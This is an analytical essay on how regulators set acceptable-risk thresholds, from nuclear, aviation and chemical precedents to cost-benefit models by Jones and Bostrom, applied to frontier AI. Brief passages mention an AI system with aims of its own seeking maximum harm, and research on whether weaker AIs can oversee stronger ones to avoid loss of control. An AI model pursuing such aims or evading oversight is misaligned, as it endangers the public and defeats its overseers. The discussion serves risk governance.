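The choice of comparison mattered as much as the percentage. The advisory committee had suggested comparing nuclear plants with coal plants. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, and it used the low end, 10, as the limit on delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant generating the same amount of electricity. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed limiting individual risk to one in 100,000 a year, twenty times the figure for prompt death that the NRC's goals imply.

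Engineers can't observe a neighbour's risk of death, so the NRC uses simpler limits on the plant in its place. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000. The three levels fit together if the containment building fails in one core accident out of ten and the release then kills one in twenty of the people within a mile:

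1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 5/10,000,000

NRC staff derived the figure for large early releases by using existing plant studies to estimate what rate would keep a plant within the goal for prompt deaths. The core-damage figure is older than the goals it now serves. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, partly because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower rate with confidence. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed it in 1981 so that an accident like Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all US reactors.

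One attempt to connect the levels failed. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but left the term undefined. The NRC's staff tried for years to define it, then gave up in 1993 after calculating that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold for AI to help set more measurable thresholds, and they treat the NRC as a rare precedent. The NRC's experience also shows how unreliable risk estimates can be. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee, have the same design and owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports that Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, and only twice as likely after some recalculation. The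 NRC decided in 1990 that such uncertainties were too large to use numerical risk goals as licensing requirements. It had already written that its guidelines should "aid professional judgment, not replace judgment with mathematical formulas".

### Britain's three limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, sets its limits as a person's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers in all but exceptional jobs, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public. The regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between these levels must make it as low as is reasonably practicable.

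The executive chose 1 in 1,000 from experience, because that was roughly the risk in the most dangerous jobs that workers and society tolerated. It made the limit ten times stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. That reason supports a stricter limit, but it would equally support one five or twenty times stricter. The executive set the lowest limit at one in a million a year because that risk is tiny compared with the ordinary dangers of life.

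Having both an upper and a lower limit makes their exact positions less important. Factories with risks of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 9,000 both exceed the public limit of 1 in 10,000. A factory at 1 in 11,000 meets that limit, but its owner still has to show that further precautions would cost far too much for what they would achieve. Most of the hard cases are therefore decided by judgement, within bounds that the regulator has set in advance.

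### One in a million

American chemical regulators also use one in a million, but they usually mean the extra chance of getting cancer from a lifetime of exposure. Spread over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, roughly seventy times stricter than the British figure of one in a million a year.

The number began as an assumption in a statistics paper. In 1959, after traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in cranberries, the US government asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which doses of such substances were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), worked out how many animals a safety test would need. They first had to define "safe", and they took "virtual safety" to mean a risk of 1 in 100 million. Nathan Mantel later explained, "We just pulled it out of a hat" (quoted in Kelly, 1991, *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable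 Risk*).

The Food and Drug Administration needed such a figure for drugs given to farm animals. The law forbade any residue of a cancer-causing drug in meat, but no laboratory can measure zero, so the agency had to decide how small a residue its tests must be able to detect. It proposed Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million in 1973 and had moved to 1 in a million by 1977. Rodricks, in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, attributes the change to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt.

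In 1991 the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly looked for the basis of the standard, which by then was influencing the clean-up of hazardous waste sites at a cost of billions of dollars. She searched the literature and telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency, Greenpeace and many others, but nobody could give her a source. One official told her she shouldn't be asking, and another thought the figure was the chance of being hit by lightning.

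Kelly's description of the number as completely arbitrary fits Mantel and Bryan's figure but is too strong for the one in a million that the agency finally adopted. According to a history of the rule, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, the agency chose that figure as a deliberate policy and explained its reasons in a 1979 notice. Officials elsewhere then lost track of those reasons as they copied the number, much as researchers in many fields copied the 5% level of statistical significance.

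Her more damaging criticism is that other officials later used one in a million as a definition of acceptable risk, though the agency had said it was not one. The agency meant a risk that was "essentially zero", too small to be worth regulating. The two ideas lead to very different decisions, because people accept many risks far greater than zero in return for some benefit. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) recounts that around 1990 Congress considered a law that would have shut any factory that added a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The risk analyst John Graham objected that a newborn child had about four chances in a million of being killed by a falling aeroplane.

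In practice, regulators were looser and less consistent. In a survey of 132 federal decisions cited by Kelly, they typically tolerated risks of around 1 in 10,000. For arsenic alone, the target risks in the Environmental Protection Agency's rules differed by a factor of a million. Some agencies have since settled on a range. The National Academies report that, after a 1987 court ruling, the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, while the risk for the greatest number of people should be no more than 1 in a million. New Jersey adopted the same two figures for waste incinerators and judges risks between them case by case.

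### Reading acceptable risk off behaviour

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to discover the acceptable level of risk, rather than choose it, by looking at what people already tolerated. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (*Science*, 1969), he assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity.

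Starr concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, like skiing, than from involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease, which is about one in a million per hour, or a little under 1% per year.

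Other researchers who reworked Starr's data in the 1970s got noticeably different curves, depending on how they measured risk and benefit. Regulators therefore couldn't just measure the benefit of a new technology, decide whether exposure to it was voluntary, and read the limit off a curve. Some activities are also hard to classify as voluntary or involuntary. Driving is voluntary for a tourist but hardly so for someone who can't get to work any other way.

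A 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption that people are content with the risks they live with. Members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, and generally thought that current risks were too high. They may have been misinformed about some of these risks, but so were the people whose behaviour Starr had measured. Drivers in 1960 accepted cars without seat belts partly because manufacturers offered few cars with them.

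### Formal analysis, precedent and professional judgement

Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues later compared Starr's method with its rivals in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book that grew out of the study for the nuclear regulator discussed earlier. One rival is formal analysis, in which someone lists the options, estimates and values their consequences, and calculates which option is best. Another is professional judgement, in which engineers, doctors or other experts use their training and experience to decide what is safe enough. Starr's method is a form of what the book calls bootstrapping, which relies on precedent. Another form compares a new hazard with natural ones, such as background radiation.

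The book uses the seven objectives mentioned earlier as its criteria. The three not yet named are that a method should be comprehensive, compatible with existing institutions and conducive to learning.

Formal analysis is logically strong, and because analysts have to write down their assumptions, critics can find the doubtful ones and later readers can learn from the mistakes. It is comprehensive only in principle, since analysts tend to leave out what they can't quantify. It is also less practical because it takes data, time and trained people. People who can't follow the mathematics may distrust a decision that depends on it, and real power within institutions may pass to whoever builds the model.

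Precedent is easier to understand and gives some protection against treating one hazard far more strictly than another. It is a weak justification, because past behaviour reflects what people knew, what they could afford and what alternatives they had. Comparisons with precedent usually cover deaths and little else, and a society that takes its past decisions as the standard will repeat its past errors. A new technology may have no suitable precedent.

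Professional judgement is the most practical of the methods. An experienced engineer can reach a decision with incomplete data, take account of details that a general rule would miss, and work within institutions that already license and employ engineers. Professional judgement is harder to evaluate, because much of the reasoning may never be written down. Professionals also have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear, so the public's acceptance depends on trust. And they learn from experience only when they find out how their decisions turned out, which seldom happens with rare disasters.

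No method satisfied all seven criteria, and Fischhoff and his colleagues did not expect anyone to find one that did. They recommended choosing a method to suit the problem, combining methods so that each could check the others, and involving the public early. Aviation also combines methods. Its limit began with precedent, officials divided it up by calculation, and engineers use judgement to decide whether a particular aircraft meets it.

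The book also argues against looking for a single acceptable number, because people accept options, and risk is only one feature of an option. Suppose a vaccine kills one recipient in 100,000. It may be well worth accepting during a deadly epidemic, but not once an equally effective vaccine with half the risk arrives, even though the first vaccine hasn't changed. An AI company deciding whether an added risk of 0.1 percentage points is acceptable therefore has to consider its alternatives, such as giving access only to vetted users or waiting six months for better safeguards.

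### Compton's three in a million

Some proposals for AI draw on a precedent from the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, which would destroy all life. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl S. Buck. According to her 1959 article, he had decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

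There are good reasons to doubt this. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, contains no such number. He wrote that he and Robert Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later denied there was ever a probability to calculate, because the physics showed that the reaction could not sustain itself. A 1946 technical report by Teller and two colleagues supports him. It compares the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and finds that the losses are always greater. This result is a safety margin rather than a risk threshold. The report still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

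That caveat matters for any limit as low as three in a million, because the calculation might be wrong. Say there was one chance in 1,000 that the physicists had made a relevant mistake, and one chance in 100 that the air would ignite if they had. The chance of both would be ten in a million, over three times the supposed limit. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb made this sort of mistake in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

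*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humanity loses control in a race to build superhuman AI. Tegmark has urged companies to calculate it before they build such systems. The paper estimates how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one in games such as debate. This could make companies' disagreements more explicit, but predicting control of a real system from those games requires far more extrapolation than Bethe needed from known physics. Even with an estimate, somebody would still have to decide how high the constant may be, and the story of Compton includes no reason for choosing three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, that chance of killing everyone amounted to some 7,000 expected deaths.

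### How far the precedents carry over to AI

In the discussion that the OECD account describes, some participants objected to copying any of these limits because AI has no accident record like aviation's, and because frontier models are new, change constantly and have no single purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The history partly supports that reply. A British official, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, eight years before the first full American study of accident risk, and the NRC's advisers were suggesting limits before Three Mile Island. Setting a limit on acceptable risk doesn't require an accident record, since the limit depends on values and comparisons. But to show that a plant met the limit, nuclear engineers could combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and even so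 they got the Watts Bar estimate wrong by a large factor. AI developers have no comparable set of components with known failure rates, although they can break a route to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each.

The FAA exempts aircraft evacuation equipment from its probability rules because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A lawmaker who thinks AI risks are equally hard to estimate could likewise require specific safeguards without having to conclude that no threshold is possible.

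Like AI models, aircraft and reactors change, and an airline that modifies a certified aircraft has to assess how the change affects the original safety case. AI developers could do the same for each new version. But a model's risk can also change while the model stays the same, because users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. An assessment made at release may therefore be out of date within months.

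The analogy is hardest to apply to intelligent adversaries. Valves fail by accident, but a terrorist looks for the moment when a failure would do most harm, and an AI system with aims of its own might too. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model. A single random attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and one who learns from each failure will do better. Adding a second safeguard may help much less than the aviation arithmetic suggests, because the attacker will look for a trick that defeats both.

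The NRC's 1983 policy left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because, as the NRC history explains, there was no basis for measuring the risk. The nuclear numbers therefore don't cover deliberate harm, which is the kind of danger that most worries people about AI and biological weapons. For sabotage, the NRC describes the strength, weapons and inside help of an attacker whom a plant must be able to repel. AI companies do something similar when they set a biological threshold at help for novices. In both fields, people have used judgement to choose the attacker, without estimating the probability of an attack.

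Copying a figure from another field is also unsafe because the number of people at risk may differ. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths protects an average person within a mile of a plant, where perhaps a few thousand people live. If a regulator applied the same 5 in ten million to an AI system that exposed all eight billion people on Earth, it would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year. That could mean a few thousand separate deaths each year or a tiny chance of one catastrophe that killed everyone, and a limit on individual risk treats the two alike. The NRC's advisers wanted to give large accidents more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small ones, but the 1986 goals do not include this weighting. Anyone who sets a limit for AI will have to decide whether to include it.

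## Can an acceptable level of risk be calculated from costs and benefits?

The NRC arrived at a tenth of one percent by comparing reactors with other dangers. A regulator could instead compare the danger of a technology with what people gain from it, and accept the risk if the gain outweighs it. This is the formal analysis that Fischhoff and his colleagues compared with precedent and professional judgement. It is the most promising way to formally derive a risk threshold.

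### The break-even risk

Suppose a company can either release a model or withhold it for good. If all goes well, releasing it brings a benefit B compared with withholding it. If disaster strikes, releasing it brings a loss L, also compared with withholding it. With p as the chance of disaster, the expected gain from release is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Release is better than withholding when this is above zero, which means that (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), and so

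p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If the disaster would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the company may accept a risk of up to 1/100, or 1%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. When L is much larger than B, multiplying L by ten divides the acceptable risk by about ten. Two people who disagree only about L, by a factor of ten, will therefore set limits about ten times apart, and no test of the model will settle their dispute. The chance of disaster doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so forecasters' wide disagreement about it affects whether a model passes but not the limit.

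Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, B is what the treatment gains for a patient who has the disease and H is the harm it does to one who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

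1 / (1 + B/H)

The same break-even formula applies to medical treatment. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, it is worth giving once the chance of disease exceeds 10%. The doctor may therefore accept up to a 90% chance of the bad outcome, which is treating a healthy person.

Djulbegovic and colleagues count the model among the most important advances in medical decision-making, but report that doctors seldom use it because its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Doctors may be making mistakes, or the calculations may leave something out. Djulbegovic and colleagues identify two faults in the calculations. Some count an outcome twice, once in the probability of the disease and again in the harm it does. Others treat a side effect as exactly as bad as the illness, whatever the patient thinks.

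Their corrected rule for a patient who has already had a blood clot shows how much the second fault matters. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of further clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad should take the drug if the risk of another clot is above 2.5% (2% ÷ 0.8). For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. So even in medicine, where trials can supply the probabilities, the threshold varies in proportion to a value judgement about how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

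### The option of waiting

A company can usually wait as well as release a model or give it up. Releasing it now has an expected value of B − p × (B + L). Suppose that another year of safety work would lower the chance of disaster from p to q, and that the delay would cost a year's benefit, b. Releasing the model next year is then worth B − b − q × (B + L), so waiting is better when

(p − q) × (B + L) > b

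Delaying a release by a year is worthwhile as long as the resulting reduction in risk, multiplied by everything at stake (L + B), exceeds the benefit lost that year. Suppose L is 99 times B and a year's benefit is 2% of B. A model with a 0.5% risk is well under the 1% break-even limit. But if another year's work would cut its risk to 0.4%, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 0.1% of 100B, or 0.1B, and forgo only 0.02B in benefit, so the company should wait. It should repeat this comparison each year and release the model once another year's work would lower the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points.

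The break-even risk is therefore the most a company should accept, and it should often accept much less. Britain's duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable works in much the same way. The rule could also supply what was missing from the AI companies' proposed waits of 14 to 90 days, if someone estimated how much the safety work done in that time would reduce the danger.

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

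In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for AI that made incomes grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. To compare lives with income, he starts from American figures that value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

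The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a parameter, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing rises towards a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American's life today as 6, the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited income would improve life by only a sixth.

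The cutoff for unlimited income at γ = 2 can be worked out by hand. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year in total, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying. A life at the ceiling is then worth 350 (7 ÷ 0.02). Without AI, ordinary growth would slowly raise wellbeing from 6 towards 7 anyway, and the total comes to 325. AI therefore adds 25 and puts 325 at risk:

25 / (25 + 325) = 7.1%

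Under these assumptions, nobody should accept more than a 7.1% chance of extinction, even in exchange for unlimited wealth starting tomorrow. Jones derives the other cutoffs from the same rule.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
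| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk from an AI that only speeds up growth falls from 35% to 1.9% as γ rises from about 1 to 3. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for γ of 2 and 3 rises to more than 25%. This is because longer life doesn't lose value the way extra income does, and it is measured in the same units as the loss.

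Jones also tried a model in which the danger builds up each year that people use the AI. With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and γ at 1, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all, for either value of γ. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he says his aim was to show which considerations matter rather than to give an exact answer.

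### Longer lives for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures everything in years of life. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it when

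(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. In each year of waiting, 2.5% of people die and safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of itself each year, waiting the first year cuts it by five percentage points, which adds 70 years of expected life (5% of 1,400). Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and so losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years. That is an expected loss of only 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and people have more to lose by dying before the launch. The best time to launch, by Bostrom's formula, is after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%.

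Bostrom presents this result as a delay, but his formula also implies a risk threshold. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, m<sub>1</sub> the rate after it and r the rate at which research lowers the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

or immediately, if it is already lower. With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 19%. It drops to 3.4% if research halves the risk every year, and rises to 69% if research removes only 1% of it. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on how quickly people can reduce it, and a figure that was right this year could be wrong once safety research sped up.

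Bostrom also includes impatience, a better quality of life after the launch, aversion to risk and a burst of safety progress once developers have the finished system to study. For many settings, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly run pause could, for example, shift the work to less careful developers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent.

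### From AI as a whole to a single model

Jones and Bostrom ask about the whole transition to advanced AI, whereas companies set thresholds for one model at a time. A company that withholds a model gives up only what that model would have added before a safer one replaced it, so the benefit B is much smaller. The loss L is just as large, because a single model could cause the disaster.

Suppose a model would be worth $100 billion to its users and developer. If a disaster killed all eight billion people and each life were valued at $10 million, roughly Jones's starting value, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. The break-even risk for the model would then be about one in 800,000, compared with several percent for AI as a whole. A legislator who took Jones's 4.9% as the limit for each release would be making a serious mistake, because after 20 releases at that level the chance of extinction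 would be about 63% (1 − 0.951<sup>20</sup>).

### Discounting and future people

Small changes in how much the future counts can change these answers greatly. Bostrom gets 97% by counting a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. At a discount rate of 3%, which economists would consider normal, 1,400 years of expected life count for about 33 and 40 years count for about 18, and his equations then give a limit of 44%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case where the initial risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by only a thousandth of its current level each year. In that case, launching at once is best without discounting, but waiting 142 years is best at a 3% discount rate.

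In Jones's model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the threshold. With γ at 2 and unlimited income, less discounting lowers the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it goes to zero as discounting disappears, because an endless future is at risk. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate means a larger population in every later century. With almost no discounting, the future with AI is about eleven times as valuable as the future without it. In a simpler version, where the population doesn't grow forever, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. It is hard to believe that a sensible threshold could depend so much on half a percentage point in a forecast of death rates.

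Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people see these differently, and they have a good reason to. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants, but extinction would leave no future generations. Anyone who cares about those generations should set a stricter limit than either model gives. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his 2026 paper. In 2003 he had argued that, if they count, even very long delays could be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

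Readers on the forum LessWrong made this their main complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that the choice of ethical framework almost entirely determines the answer. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out other things living people want, such as happy lives for their children. Another reader pointed out that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If so, the possible loss is greater than the 40 years of life that Bostrom puts at risk, and his limits are too high. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought calculations like these suited only small, well-defined problems.

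### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The break-even risk shrinks towards zero as L grows, and L can grow almost without limit if it includes future generations. Suppose, for illustration, that the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. A regulator who followed the formula would have to ban a medical model that was certain to save 9,000 people if it also added that chance of extinction.

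Nobody could show that a model's risk was below one in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than that, as with the calculations for the atomic bomb. A critic could also claim, on equally thin evidence, that banning the model adds a similar chance of extinction, because the model might have helped to stop a terrible pandemic. The decision would depend entirely on probabilities that nobody can estimate. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh any ordinary good.

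Enormous benefits cause the same problem in the opposite direction. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, unlimited income justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty. He finds this unappealing, and notes that economists have tended to use values above 1. If B and L are both infinite, the formula gives no answer.

One remedy is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Jones's ceiling on wellbeing does this for each person, but it doesn't limit the number of people, which is why his cutoff can still fall to zero. A cap on the total would prevent that, but choosing the cap would also mean choosing the threshold. For example, if no disaster may count as more than a million times worse than the benefit is good, the threshold can never be much below one in a million. Deaths beyond the cap would also count for nothing, which few people would accept.

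Another remedy is to ignore very small chances, perhaps those below one in a hundred million. But then 10,000 releases with a one-in-a-billion risk each would all be treated as having zero risk, although their combined risk would be about one in 100,000. Either remedy may be sensible in practice, but nobody can derive the cap or the cutoff from the formula.

None of this is a reason to dismiss the larger risks that people argue about. Even counting only people alive today, a 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

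### Benefits and harms that fall on different people

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose one country receives all the benefit of a model, the whole world shares a 0.5% risk of disaster, and L is 99 times B. The release passes because the risk is below the 1% break-even level. But people in other countries share the risk and get no benefit, so their own break-even risk is zero. Economists often reply that a project is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but this reply is weak when the losers would be dead and could not be compensated.

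People also differ in how much they could gain. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want the launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should also launch sooner. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept bigger gambles, because extra income would do more for them. Any single limit for everyone therefore favours some of these people over others, even if it is based on an average.

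The people who decide may also count only their own gains and losses. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors should take even riskier gambles, however much they value their own survival. For the same reason, he worried that spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

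### What a derivation can still settle

When critics on LessWrong attacked his ethical framework, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue it was the correct one. He thought it could form part of a more complete view, and that it was worth working out the implications of each position separately. The critics' complaint supports this approach, because they could name the premise they rejected.

The same approach can explain why Jones's limit is 7.1% and Bostrom's is 97%. Most of the gap comes from how much the future counts and whether AI would greatly lengthen people's lives, rather than from a deep disagreement about how much danger humanity should accept. Bostrom's limit falls to 44% with 3% discounting, and Jones's rises to 30% if AI halves the death rate. Medical researchers could at least investigate whether AI would lengthen lives that much.

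A derivation can also rule out some thresholds. In Jones's model, if γ is at least 2 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff can't exceed one in seven, whatever the growth rate or discount rate. A developer who would run a 20% risk of extinction for wealth has to reject one of those premises or Jones's value for a year of life. At the other extreme, a limit of zero makes sense only if there is no benefit or the loss is infinite.

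Thresholds for different harms can also conflict. GovAI's hypothetical example allowed an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk for an attack that does $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. The short derivation earlier allowed the same increase for an attack that kills a thousand people, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year if each life is valued at $10 million. If the benefits are the same, the limit for the deadlier attack should be ten times stricter.

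A group that can't agree on L can still narrow the choice of limit. If some members put L at 99 times the benefit and others at 999 times, their limits will range from 1% down to 0.1%. They would need some other way to choose a number within that range, but all of them should reject a limit of 5%, and none has grounds to insist on a limit of one in a million.

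## Can a capability threshold be derived from an accepted level of risk?

Suppose a company has decided how much risk to accept, using the break-even formula or another method. It can test what a model does, such as how often the model helps a beginner complete a laboratory procedure, but it can't test for risk directly. It therefore has to work out which test result corresponds to the accepted level of risk.

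Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for deriving a capability threshold from an accepted level of risk. The company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI's capabilities could lead to harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to look for the capability at which the risk would reach the threshold. The company can also use the risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. In 2024, when they wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, and seldom how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the AI, or society may have improved its defences.

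### A worked example

The limit used earlier allows an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. All the other figures in this example are invented. It assumes that five groups a year seriously attempt such an attack and that each must complete four steps.

| Step | Chance without the AI model | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
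| Choosing a workable plan | 20% | 40% |
| Getting the materials | 10% | 10% |
| Growing the agent | 10% | c |
| Releasing it so that it kills a thousand people | 5% | 5% |

Each chance assumes that the group has completed the steps before it. Without the AI model, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005

When the number is this small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one attack. The risk without the model is therefore 0.05% a year, or about one attack every 2,000 years, and the limit allows it to rise to 0.15%. With the model, the calculation becomes

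5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × c × 0.05 = 0.01 × c

This reaches 0.0015, or 0.15%, when c is 15%. The company's capability threshold is therefore 15%, so a model needs stronger safeguards if more than 15% of beginners can grow the agent with its help, compared with 10% who can do it unaided. The company could test this with a harmless organism that is equally hard to grow.

The 15% threshold depends on every other number in the table. If suppliers screened orders well enough to halve the chance of getting the materials, the total would stay within 0.15% until 30% of beginners could grow the agent. If the model led seven groups to attempt an attack instead of five, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

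The number of groups is especially hard to know, because people who plan such attacks do so in secret. Suppose the plausible range without the model is one to 20. With one group, the same calculation gives a threshold of 55%, so the company could release a model that got more than half of all beginners through the procedure. With ten groups, the threshold is 10%, so the company could release the model only if it gave no help in the laboratory. With 20, even a model that gave no help in the laboratory would exceed the limit, because its help with planning alone adds 0.2 points.

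The arithmetic doesn't determine which number in that range the company should use. The company could choose the middle or the cautious end, depending again on how it weighs missed dangers against false alarms.

### Two estimates of epidemic risk

In practice, people have mostly run this calculation forwards, from a capability to a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes the largest survey of expert views on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained certain capabilities, and if certain safeguards were in place.

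In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI had several new capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

A company that trusts the median expert and would accept only 0.1 points should therefore act well before its model matches the virologists. But the survey doesn't show how much earlier. The experts judged several capabilities together, and the company would also need their estimates for weaker ones, such as matching an average graduate student on the same test. Researchers could easily ask for these in future surveys.

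Most of the forecasters also expected AI to overtake people on the virology test only after 2030, although it had already done so. This mistake suggests that many of them didn't know the technology well, though they could still be right about the consequences.

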